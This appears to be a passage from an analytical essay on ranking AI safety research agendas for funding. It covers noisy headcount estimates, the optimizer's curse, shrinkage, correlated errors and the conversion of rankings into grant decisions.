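*The best cause will disappoint you*, a post by titotal, shows how much errors in estimates can distort a ranking. It simulates an evaluator who ranks 30 charities by lives saved per million dollars. The true effects have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives. Half of the charities are "grounded", with errors of 50 lives, and half are "speculative", with errors of 200. Over 10,000 runs, the evaluator's top charity was speculative 93 percent of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. Ignoring the speculative charities and choosing the best of the grounded ones saved nearly twice as many lives.

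The two top-ranked agendas in the running example, heuristic explanations and guaranteed-safe AI, are also the two with tenfold ranges. The high rank of heuristic explanations is probably not just luck, since five named people are few by any standard. Guaranteed-safe AI looks more like one of the speculative charities, because its lead over data attribution is small compared with the error in its count.

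#### Shrinking noisy counts

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior guess, giving noisier estimates less weight. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving instructions for AI models, applies the same method to a series of experiments. At each stage, the researchers kept the highest-scoring version. The improvements added up to 29.4 percent. *SAGE* describes this total as optimistically biased because the winning scores were partly due to luck.

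For headcounts, the natural prior guess is the median agenda in the field. Let M be that median and τ the standard deviation of the true headcounts on a logarithmic scale. The adjusted headcount is

**M × (N / M)^b, where b = τ² / (τ² + σ²)**

If the count is exact, b is 1 and the count stays the same. If the error is much larger than the real differences between agendas, b is close to 0 and the adjusted count is close to the median.

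The midpoints of Arb Research's ranges have a median of about 20 people. A reasonable guess for τ, allowing for the errors, is about 1.0, which gives a b of 0.67 for tenfold ranges and 0.96 for twofold ones.

| Agenda | Estimated N | Adjusted N | Value of one more researcher, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 141 | 130 | 1.0 units | 1.1 units |
| Sparse coding | 71 | 67 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
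| Data attribution | 42 | 41 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 32 | 27 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Heuristic explanations | 3.2 | 5.8 | 46 | 25 |

The adjustment cuts the gap between heuristic explanations and reverse engineering from 45-fold to 22-fold. But it widens guaranteed-safe AI's lead over data attribution, because it lowers guaranteed-safe AI's estimate, which was above the median. Guaranteed-safe AI's wide range would count against it only if its estimate were unusually low.

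Shrinkage can change the order of agendas only when their counts differ in reliability. For example, an estimate of 8 people with a tenfold range rises to 10.8, while an estimate of 10 with a twofold range rises to 10.3, so the two agendas change places.

#### Measurements and considered beliefs

A funder should shrink a headcount only if it is a measurement. Suppose a reviewer counts the names on an agenda's papers and websites and gets 3. This method will sometimes give too many people and sometimes too few, whatever the true number. Given the median and spread above, agendas of about 6.3 people are 13 times as common as agendas of about 1.6, so the true number is more likely to be above 3 than below it. Shrinkage corrects for this by raising the estimate.

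A reviewer who already knows the field might see the same three names, remember that most agendas are larger and that such lists miss people, and conclude that the agenda has between 3 and 12 people. If her judgement is good, the true number is as likely to be above her geometric midpoint of 6 as below it. Her estimate already accounts for the typical size of an agenda, so adjusting it towards the median would count that information twice.

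A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* found the same distinction in Smith and Winkler's paper. The original estimates of an option average out to its true value. After adjustment, the true values of all options with a given estimate average out to that estimate, so someone who chooses among adjusted estimates has no reason to expect disappointment, however many options there are.

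titotal describes a case of possible double adjustment at GiveWell. The main evidence that treating children for parasitic worms raises their later income comes from follow-ups to a single experiment, and GiveWell multiplies the result by 0.13 because it doubts that the result would replicate. titotal thinks it would be a mistake to add an adjustment for the optimizer's curse on top, since the 0.13 already allows for good luck in the trial.

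Arb Research's ranges fall between measurements and considered beliefs. The reviewers worked from public lists of names, as in a measurement, but they covered about 70 agendas and must have had some sense of what size is normal. The first two sections of the calculation above, on the average of 1/N and the certainty of the order, treated the ranges as considered beliefs. If they are measurements, the chance that guaranteed-safe AI has fewer people than data attribution rises from 66 to 75 percent. A careful funder could report the gap between heuristic explanations and reverse engineering as 22-fold to 45-fold.

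The adjustment also introduces errors. As titotal points out, nobody sees the true values, so both the real spread and the size of the errors are guesses. Errors that several estimates share make the curse weaker, so a funder who assumes independent errors will correct too much. If a few errors are enormous, such as from a count that missed an entire research group abroad, the curse is stronger than the bell curve implies.

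The best method also depends on what the funder wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about experiments, finds that choosing the best option and estimating how good the chosen option is can call for different corrections. A funder who only has to choose can skip the adjustment when all the counts are equally reliable, but she needs it if she has promised her board a certain amount of good per dollar.

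### How much of the uncertainty comes from the count

So far, V and k have been exact and equal for all agendas. In reality, a funder is much less sure of them than of the headcount. Suppose her 90 percent interval for importance spans a factor of 100 and so does her interval for tractability. Each then has a standard deviation of 1.40 in natural logs. When she multiplies independent factors, the squares of these standard deviations (the variances) add up:

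| Factor | Width of range | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, V | 100-fold | 1.96 | 44% |
| Tractability, k | 100-fold | 1.96 | 44% |
| Headcount, N | 10-fold | 0.49 | 11% |

For an agenda with a twofold range, the headcount contributes only about 1 percent.

The same funder can work out how far to trust the 45-fold gap. If her best guesses for importance and tractability are the same for both agendas, and all the errors are independent, there is about a 91 percent chance that one more researcher on heuristic explanations is worth more than one more on reverse engineering. Perfect headcounts that confirmed the midpoints would raise this by less than one percentage point. The chance that guaranteed-safe AI really ranks above data attribution is 54 percent, barely better than chance.

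The earlier comparison of tractability alone gave a 1.5 percent chance of cancelling the 45-fold gap. The chance is now about 9 percent, mostly because importance is also uncertain, and partly because a bell curve allows some values outside the 100-fold range.

The optimizer's curse also gets much worse when the funder estimates all three factors with these errors. If ten agendas are equally valuable, the one that looks best will typically look 25 times as valuable as it is, compared with 2.9 times when only the counts are wrong. Better headcounts would hardly help, but shrinking her estimates of importance and tractability would, unless those estimates are already her considered beliefs.

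#### The effect of a flatter curve

All these figures assume logarithmic returns, which means a returns exponent η of 1. If η is below 1, an error in the headcount has a smaller effect on the estimated marginal value, because its standard deviation on a log scale is multiplied by η. For example, when η is 0.5, a headcount that is a quarter of the true number makes the next researcher look only twice as valuable as she is.

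| | η = 1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in marginal value from a tenfold range, σ | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Mean marginal value above the median | 28% | 6% |
| Overestimate for the best-looking of ten equal agendas, from counts alone | 2.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Headcount's share of the variance | 11% | 3% |
| Gap between heuristic explanations and reverse engineering | 45-fold | 6.7-fold |
| Chance that the order of these two is right | 91% | 75% |

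A flatter curve reduces the effect of miscounts, but it doesn't make the ranking more reliable, because it reduces the effect of real differences in headcount by the same proportion. On counts alone, the chance that guaranteed-safe AI ranks above data attribution is still 66 percent. The errors in importance and tractability don't shrink, so they are more likely to outweigh the remaining gap.

### Adding up scores

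*Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability* (St Jules, 2020) identifies several ways 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scores can mislead someone who is uncertain.

One mistake is to average the scores. In St Jules's example, a factor has a 10 percent chance of being 1 billion and a 90 percent chance of being 1 million, so its expected value is about 101 million. Converting both possibilities into scores and then averaging them gives a score that corresponds to only 2 million, a fiftieth of the right answer. At two points for each factor of ten, the score is 3.4 points too low. (St Jules gives about 2 points, because he mixes up the base of the logarithms.) He advises averaging the values first and taking the logarithm afterwards.

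Scoring each factor at the middle of its range undervalues risky agendas most. For a factor with a 100-fold range, the expected value is 2.7 times that score. If a funder's ranges are equally wide for every agenda, the error doesn't change the ranking. If she is far less sure about heuristic explanations than about reverse engineering, she will undervalue heuristic explanations by comparison. St Jules notes that people may already favour risky options because of the optimizer's curse, so the two mistakes can partly offset each other.

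He also observes that almost nobody gives a factor a negative score, though a negative score only means a number below 1. Someone who thinks zero is the minimum will overrate very small problems. This matters when a reviewer splits an agenda into narrow pieces, each of which should have a very low importance score. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so an agenda that does more harm than good has no logarithmic score at all, and a funder who works only in scores can easily forget that an agenda could be harmful.

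### Factors that rise and fall together

The calculations above also multiplied average importance by average tractability, which gives the right expected value only if the two are uncorrelated. St Jules shows that the product is too high when they are negatively correlated and too low when they are positively correlated.

He suggests this could apply to AI. How powerful AI systems become probably affects both how much is at stake and how hard alignment is. If the most dangerous systems are also the hardest to align, then a funder who estimates stakes and difficulty separately gives too much weight to scenarios where the problem is both enormous and easy.

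Suppose importance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 units and tractability anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying their averages, 500 and 0.1, gives 50. If tractability falls steadily as importance rises, the true average of their product is about 33. If the two rise together, it is about 67.

These errors are modest, but St Jules shows that they have no fixed upper limit. With 100-fold bell-curve ranges, the product of the averages is 2.7 times too high if the logarithms of importance and tractability have a correlation of −0.5, and 7 times too high if the correlation is −1. With tenfold ranges and a correlation of −0.5, it is only 1.3 times too high.

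#### Limits on the error

St Jules also shows how to bound the error without knowing the correlation. If one factor is never negative and the other has a known minimum and maximum, the true expected value of their product lies between the first factor's average times that minimum and its average times that maximum. For heuristic explanations, suppose the headcount is certainly between 1 and 10 and is log-uniformly distributed. Neglectedness is then between 0.1 and 1, with an average of 0.39. Multiplying the averages therefore gives a result at most about four times too high or 2.6 times too low, however the headcount is related to the agenda's importance and tractability.

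The factors are probably related. St Jules points out that important or tractable problems tend to attract more resources in the future, so if N includes later effort, neglectedness may be negatively correlated with both importance and tractability.

A commenter on St Jules's post asked which organisation had made a wrong decision because of any of this. His only example was a neglectedness score for health in poor countries that perhaps should have been negative. He was more worried about analyses written by individuals, which get less review. He suggested that they give each factor a range, use the limits to check whether a correlation could change the decision, and model the correlation only if it could. Simulating it can miss very unlikely outcomes that carry most of the value.

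#### Correlated mistakes

Another commenter, who later doubted part of his argument, raised the halo effect, where someone who likes one feature of a thing also overrates its other features. A funder who finds heuristic explanations elegant may overestimate both the agenda's importance and its tractability. Her errors would then be correlated even if importance and tractability are not.

Positively correlated errors make both the winner's curse and the uncertainty worse. If a funder's errors about importance and tractability have a correlation of 0.5, the best-looking of ten equal agendas will typically look 49 times as good as it is, instead of 25. The chance that heuristic explanations is ahead of reverse engineering falls from 91 percent to 86 percent. With a correlation of −0.5, that chance would be 96 percent. The funder could reduce the halo effect by asking different people about importance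 and tractability, and by not telling either group how many people work on the agenda.

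## From a ranking to a funding decision

A ranking by V × k / N shows which agenda gains most from the next researcher. Funders usually face a larger decision, such as how to divide $10 million, and the top-ranked agenda should seldom get all of it.

### The best split of a fixed total

Suppose one funder could assign every researcher on the five agendas. To increase total value, she would move people from agendas with a low marginal value to agendas with a high one. Under logarithmic returns, she would stop when V × k / N was the same for every agenda, which means each agenda's headcount would be proportional to its V × k. An agenda with 20 percent of the total V × k should have 20 percent of the people.

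She can therefore divide each agenda's share of the total V × k by its share of the people. This ratio ranks the agendas in the same order as V × k / N and also shows how far each one is from its best size. If V and k were equal across the five agendas, each should have 58 of the 289 FTEs, 18 times the present staff of heuristic explanations. Few people who know the agendas would want that, so the table uses weights that a funder might choose instead.

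| Agenda | V × k, relative (illustrative) | Best headcount | Actual headcount | Best ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 10 | 121 | 141 | 0.85 |
| Sparse coding | 6 | 72 | 71 | 1.0 |
| Data attribution | 5 | 60 | 42 | 1.4 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 2 | 24 | 32 | 0.76 |
| Heuristic explanations | 1 | 12 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Heuristic explanations still comes first, even though this funder gives it only a tenth as much weight as reverse engineering. However, it is only nine people short, while data attribution is 18 short. Guaranteed-safe AI, which came second on headcount alone, is now last.

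In practice she can only add people. If she has money for 20 newcomers, the first five should go to heuristic explanations, which lowers that agenda's marginal value to that of data attribution. She should then divide the other 15 between the two so that their marginal values stay equal. Heuristic explanations ends up with eight and data attribution with 12, so the second-ranked agenda gets more newcomers than the first.

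The best split also depends on the returns curve. With a returns exponent of η, an agenda's best headcount is proportional to A^(1/η), where A is the value of a researcher on that agenda when all agendas have equal staff. When a researcher would do ten times as much good on one agenda as on another at equal staffing, the better agenda should have ten times as many people if η is 1 and 100 times as many if η is 0.5.

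### Grants that are not marginal

V × k / N is the value of a small addition. Under logarithmic returns, the value of adding m people is

**V × k × ln(1 + m / N)**

Ten more people on heuristic explanations would raise its headcount from 3.16 FTEs to 13.16. With logarithmic returns, the gain is ln(13.16 / 3.16), or 1.43. Multiplying the marginal value by ten gives 10 / 3.16, or 3.2, which is more than twice the actual gain under that model.

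| Agenda | Ten people, from the marginal figure | Ten people, from the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 10.2 units | 9.9 units |
| Sparse coding | 20 | 19 |
| Data attribution | 34 | 31 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 46 | 40 |
| Heuristic explanations | 456 | 206 |

*V = 1,000 units and k = 0.144 throughout (illustrative).*

The gap between heuristic explanations and reverse engineering is 21-fold for a grant of ten people and 12-fold for a grant of 30. The marginal figure overstates a grant's value per person by about 5 percent if the grant adds a tenth to an agenda's staff, and by 44 percent if it doubles the staff. A threshold, such as a minimum team size, can have the opposite effect and make a large grant worth more per person than a small one.

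A grant's size relative to existing work depends on which effort the funder counts. If she is working to a deadline five years away, the current heuristic explanations staff will supply about 16 researcher-years by then. Funding ten people for one year adds 10 researcher-years, and the marginal figure is only 29 percent too high. Funding ten people for all five years adds 50, and the marginal figure is again more than twice the true value.

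### From people to dollars

To convert from people to dollars, the funder divides by c, the cost of one researcher-year including salary, overheads and computing:

**value per dollar = V × k / (N × c)**

N × c is the agenda's annual spending, so this is the original formula with effort measured in dollars. The costs below are invented to show how the ranking can change. Data attribution has the highest cost, on the assumption that its researchers often test a method by retraining models without the examples the method picked out.

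| Agenda | One more researcher | Cost of a researcher-year (illustrative) | Value per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | 46 units | $200,000 | 228 units |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 4.6 | $200,000 | 23 |
| Data attribution | 3.4 | $700,000 | 4.9 |
| Sparse coding | 2.0 | $300,000 | 6.8 |
| Reverse engineering | 1.0 | $200,000 | 5.1 |

Data attribution falls from third place to last. Two agendas change places when the ratio of their costs per researcher exceeds the ratio of their values per researcher. Plausible differences in cost can therefore reorder the middle of the list, but the heuristic explanations agenda would need to cost 45 times as much per researcher as reverse engineering to lose its lead.

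The funder may also be short of staff time rather than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, described philanthropists who hoped to give away tens of billions of dollars for AI safety and governance in the next several years but had only a tiny number of people to find and vet projects. According to the post, a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. A funder in that position should rank agendas by value per hour of staff time.

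Differences in investigation time can outweigh even the largest gap in the ranking. Suppose a new grant for two people on heuristic explanations takes 100 hours to investigate, and adding 20 people to an existing grant on reverse engineering takes 10. The new grant is worth 71 units, or 0.7 per hour, and the addition is worth 19 units, or 1.9 per hour.

### Limits on spending

#### Too few people who can work alone

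Applicants are plentiful, but senior researchers and research managers who could supervise newcomers are scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of three years of published material on hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and that many take fewer fellows than they have room for. According to one set of interviews with hiring managers, the shortage of supervisors forces organisations to pick only people who can contribute without much supervision.

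A small agenda reaches this limit quickly. Suppose the ten newcomers to heuristic explanations are junior researchers who each do half as much work as an experienced researcher and take up a tenth of an experienced researcher's time. They add five FTEs and use up one, so the agenda grows from 3.2 to 7.2 FTEs instead of 13.2, and the grant is worth about 118 units instead of 206.

The gain from adding researchers also depends on where they come from. Someone who moves from sparse coding to data attribution adds 3.4 units to data attribution but removes 2.0 from sparse coding, for a net gain of 1.4. For recruits from outside alignment research, the only loss to subtract is the value of their previous work.

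#### No organisation to fund

An agenda can look neglected because nobody has set up a group to do the work. According to Coefficient Giving's recruitment post, its staff handle this by identifying a gap, searching for a founder, and helping the founder start quickly. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants.

Sometimes the possible founder has already applied for something smaller. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's technical team, gives an example in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing for one experiment, which is the only opportunity a funder who looked only at existing organisations would have found. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start an ambitious project in formal software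 verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. They founded the company Theorem and say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

It is unclear how often a shortage of founders holds an agenda back. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found anecdotes about how hard founders are to find, but no systematic data.

#### Other funders who would have paid

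If another funder would have paid for the same researcher, the grant's main effect is to free that funder's money. Let q be the chance of this. The value of the grant is then

(1 − q) × value of the researcher here + q × value of what the other funder does instead

Suppose the other funder would spend the freed money on a reverse engineering researcher, worth 1.0 unit. If there is an 80 percent chance that this funder would have paid for a data attribution researcher anyway, a grant for that researcher is worth 1.5 units instead of 3.4. If the chance is only 10 percent for a sparse coding researcher, that grant is worth 1.9 units instead of 2.0, so sparse coding is the better choice.

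Coefficient Giving's plans matter far more than any other funder's for estimating q. The figures in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of best guesses from public information, add up to about $550 million of AI safety grants in 2025, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving's public grants account for $400 million of that. The bulletin forecasts that it will give $1 billion in 2026, more than half of the total of about $1.8 billion.

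A good organisation can have a gap in its budget even if Coefficient Giving has not rejected it. A commenter on the recruitment post named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why a funder with so much money had not given it to them. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the past year. Coefficient Giving replied with several general reasons for such gaps. Some organisations want money from a wider range of funders. Some could spend more, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Others are waiting for its staff to have time to look at them. Only in the second case has someone judged the extra spending to be less valuable, so it would help a smaller donor to ask which case applies.

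Government funders sometimes ask applicants directly whether their research would happen without the grant. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, runs a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 and asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants have a reason to say that theirs would not, so funders learn more by asking each other.

### Funding gaps and smooth curves

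Organisations usually describe their needs as a funding gap, an amount they could use well, beyond which extra money is supposed to do much less. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017), which Max Dalton wrote mostly from Owen Cotton-Barratt's arguments, gives three reasons to expect a smooth decline instead:

1. If an organisation takes its best opportunity first, and there are no big jumps in quality between one opportunity and the next, each extra dollar does slightly less than the last.
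2. Even if there is a hard limit, donors don't know exactly where it is.
3. Money beyond the limit still has uses. The organisation can save it for next year, which frees next year's donors to give elsewhere and saves senior staff time on fundraising, or it can spend the money on becoming able to do more.

For example, suppose a group working on heuristic explanations can hire between two and eight people this year, and the funder considers each number equally likely. Money for the second hire will certainly be used this year, but money for the fifth has a 57 percent chance of being used and money for the eighth has a 14 percent chance. The funder's expected return on each additional hire therefore falls gradually, even though the group can't use any money beyond its actual hiring limit this year.

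Funding gaps are better than rankings for coordinating donors. If one charity is short of $5 million and another of $2 million, donors can give in a ratio of five to two without calculating anything. A ranking doesn't show where to stop. If five funders each read that heuristic explanations is nine people short, and each pays for nine, the agenda will have 48 people, four times its best size. A published gap that shrinks as money arrives would prevent this. The Centre for Effective Altruism warns, though, that readers may think the value of more money drops sharply once a gap is filled, even when the people who published the gap didn't mean that.

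A funder can use the returns curve to choose the agenda and the gap to decide how much to give this year.

### Estimating a grant directly

Some critics of the three-factor method think that important decisions should not rest on it. A funder wants to know how much good the next dollar does, and she can often estimate that without knowing how large the problem is or how much everyone else spends on it. Britain's health service will pay up to £20,000 (about $25,000) for an extra year of healthy life. By one older estimate, bed nets save a child's life for about $7,500, which at the British rate would buy a patient about four months of healthy life. A donor can choose bed nets on those two figures alone, without assuming that returns diminish or deciding where "global health" begins and ends.

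The critics accept that the three factors are useful when nobody has any intuition about what the next dollar would do. But they expect the factors to give only a rough ordering, which is good enough when one problem scores highest on every factor. In harder cases, they say, the funder has to study what the money would pay for.

A defender of the method replied that the separate factors are sometimes easier to judge than the effect of the next $1,000, as in technical AI safety. Another reader doubted this, since estimating the effect of 10 percent more spending also requires some idea of what a solution would cost.

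Both sides are partly right, because funders make different decisions at different stages. A funder choosing where to look among 70 agendas, or which topics to put in a call for proposals, has no specific project to evaluate yet, so the three factors are the best guide she has. Once she has two proposals with named teams and budgets, most of what matters is in the proposals, such as whether the team can do the work and what it will learn. The headcount is then useful mainly as a reminder to ask whether someone else has already done the work.

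She can also use one method to check the other. Suppose two people apply to work on heuristic explanations for a year. By the formula, their work is worth 71 units. From their plan, she estimates a 10 percent chance of a result that would solve 30 percent of the problem, which is worth 30 units. The formula assumes that newcomers are as good as the present staff and that a doubling solves 10 percent of the problem, so the difference could mean that these applicants are weaker than average or that her k is too high. If k is too high, she should lower it for every future applicant to that agenda. The check is of little use, though, if both estimates come from the same enthusiasm for the idea.

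### How funders say they choose

In explanations published in 2025 and 2026, funders treat neglect as a matter of judgement. They mostly justify their choices by the risks they worry about, expert advice and their own staff's knowledge.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) sought technical safety research, with a planned budget of about $40 million. It covered 21 areas, of which Coefficient Giving marked eight as favourites and three as areas where it would set a high bar. Coefficient Giving chose the areas with two scenarios in mind, one where AI agents close to human ability do most knowledge work and one where AI systems far exceed human ability. It also said that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to be the objectively most important set.

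The first two choices below fit a ranking by headcount, but the third goes against it:

- One favourite area is estimating the probability of rare bad behaviour from a model's internals, which is one of the main aims of heuristic explanations.
- For work on finding the features inside models, Coefficient Giving wanted to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, because they were already the most widely studied approach.
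- It set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems and for conceptual work on the risks, although few people were likely to be working on any particular new approach.

Staff knowledge can determine which areas get funded. Mendel calls his team's strategy underdeveloped, and writes that if the team isn't funding something, it often lacks the time to think about the area or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. A colleague commented that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory. The team's grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, while its headcount tripled. An agenda might therefore be small because nobody at the largest funder understands it, so its size is weak evidence of how hard the problem is. For a funder who does understand the agenda, this is one of the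 more encouraging reasons for its neglect.

The three factors appear in the team's work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement with the team for fellows of its research programme. It lists write-ups on the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects, including interviews with outside experts, but doesn't specify how fellows should measure neglectedness.

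Two other funders describe a similar mix. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* sets out the areas for a fund of over £15 million. UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates", and expert advisers help guide the fund's focus. Many of the questions are about debate and other ways of supervising capable AI systems, and UK AISI acknowledges that it has worked out other areas in less detail. Debate has no FTE figure in Arb Research's table, so a ranking by headcount would have left it out. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets one year's priorities with advice from experts in academia, industry and nonprofits, and welcomes proposals that don't match any of its listed questions.

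Headcounts came up in the argument over whether the field needs more grantmakers. A commenter on the recruitment post extrapolated the 2025 headcount to about 1,400 FTEs, assumed 50 grantmakers, and got 28 researchers per grantmaker, which he thought was manageable. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that it is more relevant to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could be working on safety if someone funded them. The commenter was unconvinced, arguing that a one-to-one ratio would surely show that there were too many grantmakers. He is right about that extreme case, but a ratio of 28 is compatible with either a shortage or a surplus, depending on how long each grant takes and how many good projects nobody has looked at. Headcount ratios have the same limitation when used to compare agendas.

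### What to report beside a ranking

A funder who shows a ranking to a board, or publishes it, should give readers enough to redo it with their own assumptions:

1. What solving each agenda's problem would mean, and who counts as working on it.
2. The source and date of each headcount, its range, and whether it covers one year, all past work or everything expected before a deadline.
3. V and k for each agenda, who estimated them, and whether those people knew the headcounts.
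4. The gap between agendas at η = 1 and at 0.5, with the chance that the order is right.
5. The value of the grant at its actual size, per person and per dollar, and the cost of a researcher-year behind the conversion.
6. Who would do the work, who would supervise them, and what they would otherwise be doing.
7. Which other funders she asked, and what they plan to do.
8. At least one direct estimate for a real proposal on the top-ranked agenda.

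More careful counting is worthwhile only if it could change which agenda a grantmaker funds. The quickest test is to redo the ranking with each headcount at the low and high ends of its range. If the same agenda gets the grant every time, she can stop counting.

When the answer does change, she can work out roughly what better counts are worth. Suppose she has $1 million for either guaranteed-safe AI or data attribution, and her best guess is that V, k and costs are the same for both. She would pick guaranteed-safe AI because its estimated headcount is lower, but its range is wide and it could easily have more people than data attribution. If she treats the ranges as 90 percent intervals, exact headcounts would raise the expected value of her grant by about 8 percent, because she could switch whenever data attribution turned out to have fewer people. That is equivalent to another $80,000,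 much more than a few days of emailing research groups would cost. If she were choosing between heuristic explanations and reverse engineering, exact headcounts would add almost nothing.

If her estimates of tractability could be anywhere in a 100-fold range, learning exactly how tractable the two agendas are would raise the value of the same grant by about 35 percent. Nobody can learn that exactly, but asking people on each agenda what they would do with twice the staff may narrow the range a good deal, and she can ask for a headcount at the same time.

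Counting is also worth more time when the people missing from the count are likely to work mostly on one agenda, as with staff at the AI companies, or when the grant would be large compared with the agenda. Agendas with no published count, such as debate and agent foundations, should be counted first, because an hour spent listing names would at least allow them to be included in the comparison.
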